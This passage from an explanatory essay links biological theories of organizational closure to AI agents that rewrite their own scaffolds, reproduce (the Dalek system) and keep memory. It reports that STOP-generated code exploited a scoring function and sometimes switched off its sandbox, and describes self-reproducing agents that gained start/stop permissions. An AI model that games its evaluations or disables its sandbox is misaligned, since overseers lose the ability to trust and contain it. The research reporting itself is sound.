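# Organizational closure in AI agents that maintain their own code, memory and infrastructure

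## What do closure and constitutive autonomy mean?

Organizational closure is a concept from theoretical biology. A system has it when its working parts produce and maintain one another, so that none of them would last long without the rest. The standard example is a living cell. Its enzymes, membrane and protein-making machinery all wear out, and the cell rebuilds each of them with the help of the others. A car lacks closure because people make and replace its parts. Biologists and philosophers use the concept to explain how organisms differ from ordinary machines, and many of them hold that only a system with organizational closure is fully autonomous.

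An AI agent is a language model together with the software, memory and tools that let it act over many steps, for instance to write a program, test it and correct it. Some agents rewrite their own software, maintain long-term memories and, in a few experiments, manage a budget for the computing they use. Whether any of this amounts to closure depends on which parts of the agent maintain which other parts.

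The weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that make up the language model. The scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is the code and instructions around the model that determine what text reaches it, which tools it can use and when it runs. Persistent memory is text or data that the agent writes in one session and reads in a later one. The host is whatever the agent runs on that does not count as part of it: the operating system, hardware, network and electric power. If a coding agent saves a note about a bug on Monday and reads it on Tuesday, saving the note changes its persistent memory but not its weights or, in most cases, its scaffold.

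### Two kinds of autonomy

Researchers in artificial life, the attempt to build or simulate lifelike systems, have long disagreed about what "autonomous" means. In *Autonomy*, Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) sorted the rival uses into two groups.

A system has behavioural autonomy to the degree that it can act for long periods without outside direction, regardless of who built or maintains it. Definitions vary in strictness. The roboticist Rodney Brooks used the word for robots that carry all their energy and computing power on board, which would exclude an agent that sends every request to a model in a distant data centre. Other researchers look for goals, or for reliable performance in surroundings that nobody fully foresaw. Franklin was willing to count even a thermostat, arguing that it too has one overriding concern, what to do next. Froese and colleagues complain that systems often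 meet such requirements trivially, which threatens to make the concept meaningless.

A system has constitutive autonomy when it produces and maintains the organization that defines it. A bacterium does this continuously. A robot does not, no matter how long it operates without help, because it stays in one piece even when it is doing nothing. This notion is more precise than the behavioural one, but it excludes nearly everything that artificial life researchers have built.

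An agent can easily have one kind of autonomy without the other. Working unattended for a month is good evidence of behavioural autonomy, but it does not show either way whether the agent has constitutive autonomy. That depends on where the agent's parts come from and what maintains them.

### Autopoiesis, efficient causes and work

The constitutive notion grew out of Chilean biology of the early 1970s. In *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), Maturana and Varela describe living things as autopoietic (roughly, "self-making") machines. An autopoietic machine is a network of processes that produces components, which continuously regenerate the network and mark the machine off as a concrete unit in space. In a cell, chemical reactions make the enzymes and the membrane; the enzymes keep the reactions running, and the membrane keeps them together. A car is not autopoietic, because none of its internal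 processes makes car parts. Neither is a crystal, because its lattice is static and its components are not replaced. Maturana and Varela call machines that produce something other than themselves allopoietic.

They also insist that a machine's organization, the relations that define it, does not depend on what its components are. So the definition does not mention chemistry, and Varela, Maturana and Uribe's *Autopoiesis*, the 1974 paper that set it out for English readers, included a computer simulation of a minimal case. Varela loosened the idea further in 1979, defining a system as organizationally closed when its processes depend on one another for their generation and together make up a recognisable unit, whether or not they physically manufacture anything. This made autopoietic systems one prominent class of autonomous systems.

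Many lifeless systems also consist of processes that depend on one another in a circle. *What makes biological organisation teleological?* (Mossio and Bich, 2014) gives the example of the water cycle. Clouds produce rain, rain feeds rivers, rivers fill lakes, and lakes help form clouds again. Each stage helps to produce the next and so, eventually, itself. If closure means only mutual dependence, it does not distinguish organisms from the water cycle.

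In *Life Itself* (1991), the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen distinguished two kinds of cause, using the notation f: A → B. In a reaction, A is the molecules that enter, B is the molecules that come out, and f is the enzyme that turns one into the other. A is the material cause of B because B is made from it. The enzyme f is the efficient cause because it brings about the change without becoming part of the product. Another reaction made the enzyme, and that reaction had its own efficient cause, which also had to be made. In Rosen's view, an organism is a material system that makes every efficient cause it contains, so tracing these causes never leads outside the system. Rosen called such a system "closed to efficient causation" and held that no computation could reproduce it. Materials can still enter and leave freely. The water cycle is not closed in this sense, because the efficient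 causes that turn rain into river and river into lake, such as the slope of the ground and the heat of the sun, come from outside the cycle.

Rosen did not supply a way to recognise an efficient cause in a real system. Stuart Kauffman, another theoretical biologist, helped with this by drawing on thermodynamics. Gunpowder that burns in the open gives off heat in all directions, but inside a cannon barrel the same release of energy drives a ball. Work, in the physicist's sense, is energy released under constraint, and here the barrel is the constraint. Making the barrel also took work, as making constraints typically does.

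A cell does the work of building its own constraints, whereas a foundry builds those of a cannon or a steam engine. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) gives a schematic example in which three constraints, A, B and C, channel the energy of three processes, and the work those processes do constructs A, B and C. Kauffman's own account of an autonomous agent added reproduction. According to *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016), he settled on a self-replicating system that can perform at least one thermodynamic work cycle, a view close to autopoiesis but with energy and work in place of the abstract "production of components".

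Mossio and Bich point out that the work-constraint cycle describes a system rebuilding what constrains it, but does not specify how the constraints must relate to one another. A single constraint that happened to sustain itself would therefore fit the description as well as a cell does.

### Constraints, dependence and closure

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, combine Rosen's and Kauffman's ideas. They interpret Rosen's efficient causes as constraints, in much the same sense as Kauffman, and treat closure as a property of a set of constraints.

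In a process where A becomes B, something (C) is a constraint at a time scale τ if it meets two conditions. First, C changes what happens to B at τ. Second, the aspects of C that make this difference stay unchanged at τ throughout the process.

Whether something counts as a constraint depends on the time scale. An enzyme changes over very short times, because it binds to the reacting molecule and then lets go, and over much longer times it decays. But by the end of the reaction it is back in its initial shape, so the definition makes it a constraint on the reaction only at the scale of the reaction. A bacterium may digest lactose for as long as lactose keeps arriving, but the relevant τ is the time that the enzyme lactase needs to digest a given quantity. Blood vessels meet the same two conditions. They deliver oxygen to the neighbourhood of every cell, where otherwise it would only diffuse,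 and their layout stays the same while the oxygen travels, though new vessels grow over longer periods.

A constraint channels a flow of matter or energy without supplying any of it. Montévil and Mossio attribute the heart's push on the blood to chemical energy stored in the muscle cells, which each beat uses up. The constraint is the heart's architecture, which directs that energy and stays mostly intact through the beat. Fuel is therefore not a constraint on the process that burns it. A process could usually happen without its constraints, at least in principle. A reaction that an enzyme speeds up, for example, could happen without the enzyme, but it might take centuries.

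Constraints degrade over long times, so something has to repair or replace them. A constraint C₁ at time scale τ₁ depends on C₂ if C₂, at a time scale τ₂, constrains a process that produces the aspects of C₁ that matter to its role as a constraint.

For example, an enzyme constrains a reaction at τ₁. The cell makes the enzyme in a different process, translation, in which ribosomes (the cell's protein-building machines) string amino acids together in the order given by a strand of messenger RNA. Translation needs the ribosomes and the strand but does not consume them, so both are constraints at τ₂. The enzyme is a product of translation and does not constrain it. The enzyme therefore depends on the ribosomes and the messenger RNA, even though neither takes part in the reaction that the enzyme speeds up.

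For a dependence of this kind, one constraint must help make or repair the other. A supply chain doesn't meet this condition, though it is easily mistaken for such a dependence. Suppose a channel in the membrane lets sugar into the cell, and an enzyme splits the sugar. The enzyme's reaction needs the sugar, but the channel does nothing to build or repair the enzyme by admitting it. The two constraints just act in turn on the same chain of processes.

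A dependence may also be direct or indirect. It is direct if the process that C₂ constrains is the last to contribute to at least one relevant aspect of C₁. In cells with a nucleus, for example, other proteins help a new enzyme mature after translation, so the enzyme's final shape depends directly on those proteins and only indirectly on the messenger RNA. The number of enzyme molecules, however, depends directly on the messenger RNA.

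With these pieces in place, Montévil and Mossio can define closure. A set C of constraints realises "overall closure" if every constraint Cᵢ in it passes two tests:

1. Cᵢ "depends directly on at least one other constraint belonging to C", which makes it a dependent constraint.
2. Something in the set relies on Cᵢ in turn: there must be "at least one other constraint Cⱼ belonging to C which depends on Cᵢ". This makes it a generative constraint.

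The set realises "strict closure" if, in addition, "C cannot be split into two closed sets". This condition keeps two separate organisms from counting as one system. "Closure" without an adjective normally means strict closure.

Their illustration has five constraints. C₂, C₃ and C₄ form the closed set, because each depends on another of the three and helps to produce another. C₁ depends on other constraints, but nothing depends on it. C₅ helps to produce something in the network, but nothing in the network produces C₅. C₁ and C₅ therefore belong to the closed set's environment, however much they interact with it.

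The chain of dependence in the enzyme example closes into a loop because enzymes help build new ribosomes and copy genes into messenger RNA. Time scales cannot get longer at every step around a loop, so closure always involves both fast constraints that depend on slower processes and slow constraints that depend on faster ones. Alkaline phosphatase is an example of the second kind of dependence, because this enzyme constrains the hardening of bone, which is much slower than the enzyme's own production.

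Montévil and Mossio acknowledge that nobody has a complete list of the mutually dependent constraints in a real organism. As a working rule, they propose ascribing closure only to the largest closed set in the best description available. A subset found to belong to a larger closed system does not count as closed by itself. This raises the worry that organisms that rely on one another would merge into one larger system. Part of their reply is to distinguish direct from indirect dependence. In a band of people where some hunt and others cook, everyone depends on everyone else, but the dependence on hunting is presumably indirect, because other processes come between the hunt and the maintenance of anyone's body. The band would then have overall closure without strict closure, and its members would remain distinct systems.

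### Open to energy, closed in organization

An organizationally closed system can still be open to its environment. The most common misunderstanding of "closure" is that it means the system is sealed, but a cell that took nothing in would soon die. The psychologist Jean Piaget, who gave the first clear formulation of organizational closure in 1967, paired it from the start with thermodynamic openness, the steady passage of matter and energy through the living body.

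Closure concerns only where a system's constraints come from. In the system's processes, matter and energy enter, change and leave. Constraints direct these processes and stay unchanged at the relevant time scales. A cell uses up sugar, so sugar is an input rather than a constraint, and the cell can get all of it from outside and still be closed. Some constraints can also come from outside. Montévil and Mossio say that closure always holds relative to a set of boundary conditions, which include independent constraints such as C₅ in their illustration. A system's reliance on something it did not make therefore does not by itself show that it lacks closure.

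A thermostat fails for a different reason. It is a good example of homeostasis because it uses feedback to hold a variable within a range, but the device must already exist for the feedback to work. The sensor constrains the heater, but the heat does nothing to produce or repair the sensor, the switch or the wiring. Mossio and Bich contrast this with an organism, whose organization produces and maintains the components that take part in the feedback.

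A candle flame is a harder case, because it does contribute to its own survival. The philosopher Mark Bickhard noted that it keeps itself hot enough to burn, vaporises wax into fuel, and sets up a draught that brings in oxygen and carries waste away. Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013), in *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems*, group flames with hurricanes and with Bénard cells, the regular patterns of rolling motion that form in a liquid heated from below. In each of these, a flow of energy produces one large-scale structure, which acts on its surroundings in a way that helps it persist. Mossio and colleagues call this minimal self-maintenance. Closure requires several constraints that depend on each other, and each of these systems has only one. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) likewise places the step from passive dissipation to active self-maintenance between the flame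 and the living cell.

Some physicists and philosophers deny that a flame maintains itself at all. They hold that outside conditions fully determine what such structures do, and that the observer reads self-maintenance into them. The dispute was open when Mossio and Bich reviewed it, but the flame lacks closure either way.

Examples like the flame raise the question of whether constitutive autonomy comes in degrees. Varela thought it doesn't, since a system is either autopoietic or not. Froese and colleagues contrast this with Bickhard's view that systems make more or fewer active contributions to their own persistence, and with Barandiaran and Moreno's suggestion that autonomy grows as a system generates more of its own constraints. Froese and colleagues also mention a possible scale from negative feedback through homeostasis to autopoiesis, but say its stages need better definitions before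 anyone can use it for measurement.

Under the 2015 definition, any given set of constraints is either closed or not, but one can still count how many of the constraints a system relies on fall inside the closed set and how many fall outside. For a partly self-maintaining system, this count will often be more informative than whether the set is closed.

### Agency, norms and purposes

Theorists in this tradition also use the word "agent" much more strictly than engineers do. Engineers call any language model with tools and a scaffold an agent. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) starts from a description meant to be uncontroversial: an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, within an environment. The paper draws three conditions from this description.

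To be an individual, a system must distinguish itself from its surroundings. If an observer has to draw the line, we need to know what makes the observer an individual, and so on without end. On this view, most robots count as units only because their parts are bolted together or because the designer finds the whole useful.

Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the active source of what passes between it and the environment. The energy supply is not a reliable test of this, because a gliding bird supplies hardly any energy and is still doing something. Statistical signs of causation are not reliable either, because a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it follow almost the same path. Barandiaran and colleagues settle for a condition weaker than causation. They write the interaction as two coupled equations, one for the state S of the system and one for the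 state E of the environment, under a set of conditions Q. These equations treat the two sides alike. The asymmetry lies in a third relation, Δp = H(S), which holds only for some interval of time and in which the system's own state changes p, a part of Q. The diver makes such a change by leaping, and after that gravity determines the path.

Normativity is the requirement that the interaction can succeed or fail by a standard that the system itself generates. Planets cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. A bacterium can fail to find food. The three conditions are separate, as five of their test cases show:

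| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | no |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | yes | yes | yes | yes |

These conditions rest on a fuller definition from Barandiaran and colleagues, in which an agent is a network of processes that each depend on at least one other and enable at least one other. Any process would tend to run down if cut off from the rest, which theorists call precariousness. The network must also adjust how it interacts with the environment in ways that help keep some of its own processes going.

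This resembles closure of constraints but is looser, because it covers processes in general. The authors expect that habits, patterns of brain activity or social practices might form such networks. On this view, being alive is sufficient for agency, at least where survival requires regulating one's surroundings, but it is not necessary. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?* (2025), makes the same observation about the three conditions and applies them to groups and to combinations of humans and machines.

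A footnote in *Defining Agency* adds a further restriction, which it describes as hard to spell out: the system as a whole must do the regulating. If one subsystem regulates the rest by a fixed norm, regardless of the state of the whole, it acts as an external constraint and lies outside the system's sphere of influence. Such a central controller would count against agency even if it were physically inside the machine.

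Mossio and Bich explain why norms need closure by distinguishing extrinsic from intrinsic goals. A knife's goal of cutting is extrinsic because it comes from the people who design and use knives, and it is not the knife's own continued existence. A thermostat can miss its set temperature, but that goal is extrinsic too. Cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of feedback and control, defined a goal as the range within which a mechanism keeps its variable. This definition is the same whether a designer chose the range or the system's survival fixes it, so feedback is not enough to tell the two kinds of goal apart.

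The goal of a closed system is its own continued existence. Its activity helps maintain the constraints that make that activity possible, and if it behaves otherwise it ceases to exist. The conditions for its existence therefore serve as norms for its activity, and no outsider has to supply them. The system's parts have functions for the same reason. Moving blood is the heart's function because the heart, by constraining how blood moves, helps maintain the organization that maintains the heart.

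According to Mossio and Bich, a system has purposes of its own only when its activity helps determine the conditions under which that activity can take place. Circularity without closure is not enough. A river digs its own bed, but the water cycle would exist even if rivers did not do this, because the ground and the sun already determine the conditions under which water circulates.

Most biologists who speak of purposes ground them instead in natural selection. On their account, a trait is for whatever effect caused ancestors with that trait to survive and reproduce. Mossio and Bich object that selection presupposes organisms that already keep themselves alive, and that ancestry leaves out what a living individual is doing now. The two accounts can also differ on particular cases. Mark Bedau suggested that certain crystals might reproduce with variation and so undergo natural selection.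 They would then have purposes on the evolutionary account, even though they lack closure. Maturana and Varela rejected purposes altogether. They held that the "aims" of an autopoietic machine exist only in observers' descriptions. So one can accept closure as the mark of living organization and still deny that it gives organisms purposes.

Mossio and Bich accept that, on their view, anything with closure would have purposes, whether or not it was alive. When they wrote, they knew of no clear example outside biology apart from theoretical and computational models. They suspected that a material example would need chemistry so complex that it would be a borderline case of life.

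## What happens when agents rewrite their own scaffolding?

A scaffold is ordinary code, and language models can write code, so an agent can edit the software that runs it. Since 2023, researchers have built loops in which a model proposes a change to the scaffold, a test measures how well the changed version works, and a rule decides which version the next round starts from. People design the loop but do not edit the code between rounds, and the model's weights stay fixed.

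### A program that improves itself

An early version of the loop ran on GPT-4. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started from an "improver", a short program I with three inputs: a scoring function u for some task, a current solution s, and a language model L. It returns a new solution,

s′ = I(u, s, L),

which should score higher than s. The first improver, which the researchers wrote by hand, was very simple. It asked the model for several candidate solutions and returned whichever scored best.

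An improver is itself a piece of text, so it can take its own code as the solution to improve. For this it needs a way to score improvers. Zelikman and colleagues used û(I), the average score of the solutions that I produces over a set of tasks. Round t of the loop is then

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L).

The current improver calls the model to write an improver that is better at the tasks. Only the improver's code changes. The researchers fixed the model, the tasks, the scoring functions and the number of rounds.

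The main task was to predict labels that follow a hidden rule, given examples in which some labels are wrong. The average score on fresh examples rose over the first three rounds with GPT-4, but fell with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, two weaker models. GPT-3.5 was more likely to propose edits that damaged the improver, and the damaged improver then made the next edit.

One of the GPT-4 improvers also did better than the original on five tasks not used in the loop. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on random 3-SAT logic puzzles, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on an assignment problem.

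The loop can also exploit a fixed scoring function. In one case the generated code returned its predictions in an array of the wrong shape, and the scoring function calculated an accuracy of over 1000%. The researchers also checked how often the model switched off the sandbox, a restricted environment for running untested code. A simple text search flagged 0.42% of 10,000 improvements by GPT-4, and a written warning did not reduce the rate. Zelikman and colleagues did not regard STOP as full recursive self-improvement, because the model itself never changed.

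### A growing family of agents

STOP keeps one improver at a time, so a bad edit can harm every later round. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps an archive of agents instead. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are not feasible for real AI systems, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new version on a benchmark.

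The system starts with a single coding agent, a small Python program built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents and uses the parent's benchmark record to propose one new feature, which the parent adds to a copy of its own code. If this child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score.

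After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real problems in open-source Python projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. Some changes were to the agent's tools, such as replacing a few lines of a file instead of the whole file. Others changed how it worked, such as making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best.

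Two comparisons suggest that both the self-editing and the archive mattered. Progress soon tapered off when the first agent made all the edits, and a bad edit made later progress harder when the system kept only the latest working version. The gains also carried over when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced 3.5, with the first agent solving 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%.

The agents could not change the benchmark, how the archive worked or the rule for picking parents. In *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) found that most self-improving agents similarly relied on fixed loops designed by humans. Liu and van der Schaar expect such loops to generalise poorly and to scale badly as agents become more capable.

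The Darwin Gödel Machine paper's first author soon identified another fixed part, the handwritten prompt used to generate proposals for new features. A model received the agent's code, its log and the official test results in this prompt, with an instruction to propose one improvement to the agent's coding ability. No agent could edit the prompt. The design also assumed that getting better at the benchmark makes an agent better at editing itself. That is plausible when the benchmark tests coding, because self-editing is also coding, but not when it tests, say, poetry.

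Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, therefore put the editor inside the program it edits. A hyperagent consists of a task agent, which does the job, and a meta agent, which rewrites the code of both. The meta agent's first instruction was simply to modify any part of the codebase.

On Polyglot, hyperagents went from 8.4% to 26.7%, which is roughly the gain of the earlier system. They also improved at two jobs for which the earlier system needed hand-tailoring:

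- **Predicting whether conferences accepted papers.** Accuracy on unseen papers rose from 0 to 0.710, and a reviewer program that people had designed scored 0.630. The zero is misleading, because the first agent failed only by giving its answers in the wrong format.
- **Designing rewards for training a simulated robot.** The score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 of a standard reward.

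When the researchers tailored the Darwin Gödel Machine to these jobs by hand, it scored 0.590 and 0.348. The differences from the hyperagents' scores were not statistically significant.

A transfer test gives better evidence that the editor had improved. The researchers took hyperagents that had evolved on papers and robots, froze their meta agents, and gave them 50 rounds to produce a grader for olympiad mathematics. The median accuracy was 0.630, whereas the original meta agent made no progress. Transferring only the meta agent gave almost the same gain, reaching 0.620, while transferring only the task agent gave 0.100. The evolved meta agents had added a memory of earlier results and code for tracking performance, which the researchers had not built in. With 200 rounds and no freezing, however, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and fresh ones 0.610, a difference that could be chance.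 The inherited skill helped early on, but there is no firm evidence yet that it compounds.

The researchers still fixed the evaluator, the task data, the model, the number of rounds and, except in a preliminary trial, the rule for picking parents. This rule gives each agent in the archive a weight

wᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(−10(αᵢ − α_mid))) × 1/(1 + nᵢ),

where αᵢ is the agent's score, α_mid is the average of the three best scores, and nᵢ is the number of working children it already has. The chance of being a parent is proportional to the weight. A childless agent that scores exactly α_mid has weight 0.5, which drops to 0.25 after one child. People thus decided both what counts as success and how much it matters for having descendants. The paper is frank about this: "Every implemented system has some fixed boundary".

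The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the success of an agent's whole line of descendants, and Live-SWE-agent, which rewrites its own tools during a task.

### More attempts or a better scaffold?

These loops take a lot of time and computing. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench takes about two weeks. An alternative, called test-time scaling, is to leave the scaffold alone and use the same computing for more attempts at each task.

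Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, found that earlier studies of automatic scaffold rewriting had not made this comparison with equal resources and had tuned scaffolds on the same benchmark tasks they used to report results. Wang and colleagues gave every method the same feedback and up to five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini).

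| Method | No tests available | Tests available, final answer | Tests available, any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the initial scaffold | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Rewriting one scaffold for all tasks | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Rewriting the scaffold separately for each task | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

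In every column, the method with the best average result leaves the scaffold unchanged. Without tests, rewriting a shared scaffold did slightly worse than a single attempt with the original scaffold.

The middle column is slightly unfair to the shared scaffold, because the best of the independent attempts is chosen using the tests. Someone with a new task may have no tests, but a scaffold that worked on unseen tasks would still help them. So Wang and colleagues evolved a scaffold on 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose the best version, and tried it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after the scaffold evolved.

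The results were different for games. On ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to discover the rules of an unfamiliar visual game, rewriting the scaffold during play raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2, gains of about 80% over repeated refinement with a fixed scaffold. On the long games in another benchmark, EdgeBench, the gain was about 11%. The agents wrote tools for tasks such as comparing frames and marking routes. Because they fitted each scaffold to a single game, the results show that rewriting can help an agent adapt but don't show that it yields a generally better agent.

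Wang and colleagues tested Agentic Harness Engineering, not the Darwin Gödel Machine or hyperagents. Those two systems did improve on tasks that were not used in their search, which answers part of the criticism. But neither paper compares its system with repeated attempts at equal cost, and one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's discoveries was to make several attempts and pick one, so some of its gain may come from test-time scaling. The age of the models probably matters too. Wang and colleagues suggest that a command line and a basic prompt are now enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks that a model can solve at all, whereas a scaffold could add more to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

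### What does "itself" refer to?

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a parent agent writes a changed copy of itself and stays in the archive as it was, so strictly speaking no agent modifies itself. One could say that the lineage modifies itself, or that the whole system does, although the system's benchmark and its rule for picking parents never change.

*Dalek* (Xie, 2026) argues that this problem is general, and that "the agent modifies itself" has no settled meaning until someone draws a boundary around the agent, because without one there is no way to tell whether the agent changed or something near it did. Engineers usually build an agent as a model with other software around it. A loader installs new parts, a process manager restarts the agent, and a deployment script copies or upgrades it. If the model writes a new tool, this surrounding software determines whether the tool survives a restart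 or reaches a copy. It also determines whether the same model and prompt, deployed twice, make one agent or two.

Xie's remedy is to declare a host by explicitly listing what it supplies. The list must include everything that could affect a claim about the machine but isn't part of the machine. Xie credits the machine with improving itself only if it also contains the rules for building a successor and passes them on to that successor. If an outside service builds the successor, the ability to build belongs to that service. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents write their successors' code, but by this standard, part of the ability to produce successors belongs to the program that selects parents and stores their children.

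Declaring a boundary between an agent and its host makes a claim of self-maintenance precise, but the claim's significance depends largely on which parts are counted as the agent's. A designer could assign nearly everything to the host and truthfully report that the little that remained maintained itself.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

Dalek is Xie's attempt to build an agent that meets these requirements. Its core is the mathematician John von Neumann's 1948 design, in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, for a machine that builds copies of itself. Such a machine needs a description to build from. If that description had to cover the whole machine, it would have to include a description of itself, and so on without end.

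Von Neumann avoided the regress by dividing the work among four components:

- The constructor, A, reads a description and builds the machine that it describes.
- The copier, B, duplicates a description without interpreting it.
- The controller, C, has A build the new machine and B copy the description, puts the copy into the new machine, and starts it.
- The description, G, covers A, B, C and any extra equipment D that the machine carries, but not G itself.

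The complete machine, E = (A + B + C + D) + G, uses its description, G, twice. The constructor follows G as instructions to build a new A + B + C + D, and the copier duplicates G as text, which supplies the one part the instructions leave out. Cells similarly read DNA to make proteins and copy it when they divide. Working from a description is also better than copying the machine directly because the description stays fixed, while a running machine changes as it is examined.

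Von Neumann assumed that the environment supplies the basic parts and the physics. How much to assume is a delicate choice. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, quotes his 1949 warning that if the parts are too large and do too much, "you lose the problem at the moment of defining it".

### How Dalek works

Dalek's host supplies three services:

- **Execution.** The host loads and runs code, and can start a separate process. Without separate processes, no offspring could outlive its parent.
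- **Storage.** The host reads and writes files, and can add a line to a file permanently.
- **Networking.** The host sends and receives messages.

In the experiments, the host was Linux with Python 3 and a file system, and files served as message inboxes. Xie calls Dalek "closed" in the sense that everything else relevant to its claims is inside the machine, which is different from closure of constraints.

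The machine's parts are small programs that exchange messages. A runtime delivers the messages and records them in ledgers that no part can alter, where it also records every installation or removal of a part. After a shutdown, the runtime reads the ledgers and reinstalls the parts they list, but anything a part held only in working memory is lost. Offspring inherit the runtime because its text is part of the description G, but they do not inherit the parent's history. Xie treats an individual machine as the pair (G, H), where H is its history, so two machines with identical descriptions are still two individuals.

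One group of parts in Dalek contains von Neumann's constructor, copier and controller. A second, the registry, keeps the description up to date as the machine gains and loses parts. Von Neumann's design had no such part, and its description did not grow. In place of the idle extra equipment D, Dalek has an "author", a language model paired with a component that tests the model's code. The author has no special privileges and has to send the constructor a request to install a part, as an outsider would.

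The machine contains a short program with a prompt, which calls a DeepSeek model on a remote server. Offspring inherit this program, but the model's weights stay outside the machine. Xie acknowledges that new ideas come from outside, from the remote model or a person, and claims only that the machine organises what to do with them. Von Neumann's warning about large parts still seems to apply. The list of host services is short partly because one of them, networking, gives access to an entire language model.

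The first experiment, E1, shows what installing a part adds. Xie asked a machine with no tool for handling files to write "hello" into a file and read it back. The model wrote a tool, failed two tests, passed the third, had the constructor install the tool, and then used it, all in about ninety seconds. The model could have written the file directly from its test component, as it had in an earlier run. Installing the tool gave it a name and let it survive restarts and pass to offspring. The offspring did not inherit the file containing "hello", which belonged to the host.

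### Deleted parts and dead neighbours

In experiment E5, Xie removed the machine's controller, and the machine produced no offspring when asked. Xie then sent the model a 1,451-character specification of how a controller must respond to messages, with none of the old code. The model wrote a replacement of 2,112 characters, tested it, and asked the constructor to install it. The parent used the new controller to produce a child, which used its inherited copy to produce a grandchild. All three generations carried the same controller text.

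The old controller's code was still in the machine's history, but the author couldn't access it, and the new code had a different structure. Xie reasonably concludes that the model rewrote the controller rather than restoring a backup. The author also had no permission to start or stop machines, but it requested both permissions for the new controller, and the constructor granted them. The policy for approving such requests is in the constructor's own code, which the machine can replace.

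Experiment E4 concerned the runtime, the deepest layer that Dalek inherits. A machine cannot change the runtime it is using, but it can write a different one into its offspring's description. Xie installed a controller that wrote in a runtime that adds a small mark to every line of the ledger. The mark appeared in the child's and grandchild's ledgers but not in the parent's. So a changed runtime can be inherited, and machines that run on it can still reproduce. However, Xie wrote the change, no language model took part, and the change did not affect any of the rules by which the machine operates.

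Machines can also restart one another, though in experiment E2 a person first had to diagnose a fault. Three machines ran parts that the model had written to a specification, including one that checked on the other machines and restarted any that had gone silent. When Xie killed one of the machines, a neighbour detected the failure but couldn't restart it because the model had put the restart command in the wrong format. Xie diagnosed the fault and sent the diagnosis, with the old code, to the neighbour's author. About seventy seconds later, the author had written a corrected part and requested its installation. At its next check, the new part restarted the dead machine, which rebuilt itself from its own ledgers.

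A simpler kind of repair needed no model. In experiment E3, Xie deleted the ledger of one group of parts while the machine was off. When the machine was turned back on, the constructor compared the machine with its description and rebuilt the missing group, but the group's history was lost.

From these cases Xie derives four conditions under which a machine can recover a lost part:

1. The machine can still run.
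2. The part that receives requests for the constructor is working, or a successor is ready.
3. An author is available, either inside the machine or through a message from outside.
4. A description of the lost part, a specification, or some other standard for judging a replacement still exists.

The second condition fails if the receiving part stops without a successor, because installing a new one would require the part that is missing. The first can fail because of a single message. If processing a message crashes the runtime, the machine restarts, finds the message unfinished in its ledger, retries it and crashes again. A neighbour cannot help, because restarting the machine only repeats the cycle. That individual machine cannot recover, although its design may survive in its descendants.

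Dalek depends most on people for the fourth condition. In the experiments with a language model, the tasks, specifications, diagnoses and judgement of whether a result was wanted all came from outside the machine. The machine did not detect that it had lost its controller, or decide that it should have one. Xie leaves it to future work to put specifications inside the description, where a machine could use them to judge its own repairs.

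Xie also ran each live-model experiment only once. The ledgers show that each repair happened and the steps involved, but one run is very weak evidence of how often a repair would succeed.

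## Can an agent keep itself going with its own memory and budget?

A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so an agent can keep information only by writing it down outside the model and reading it back in later. Somebody also has to pay for the computing each call uses. Since 2025, researchers and hobbyists have built agents that manage their own notes and a budget.

### How an agent remembers

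Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy in March and asks for a cake recipe in June. If the scaffold saved a note in March and adds it to the prompt in June, the model will probably leave out the nuts, because the note is part of the text it responds to.

Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A-MEM*, describe a memory system of this kind. It stores each exchange as a note,

mᵢ = {cᵢ, tᵢ, Kᵢ, Gᵢ, Xᵢ, eᵢ, Lᵢ}.

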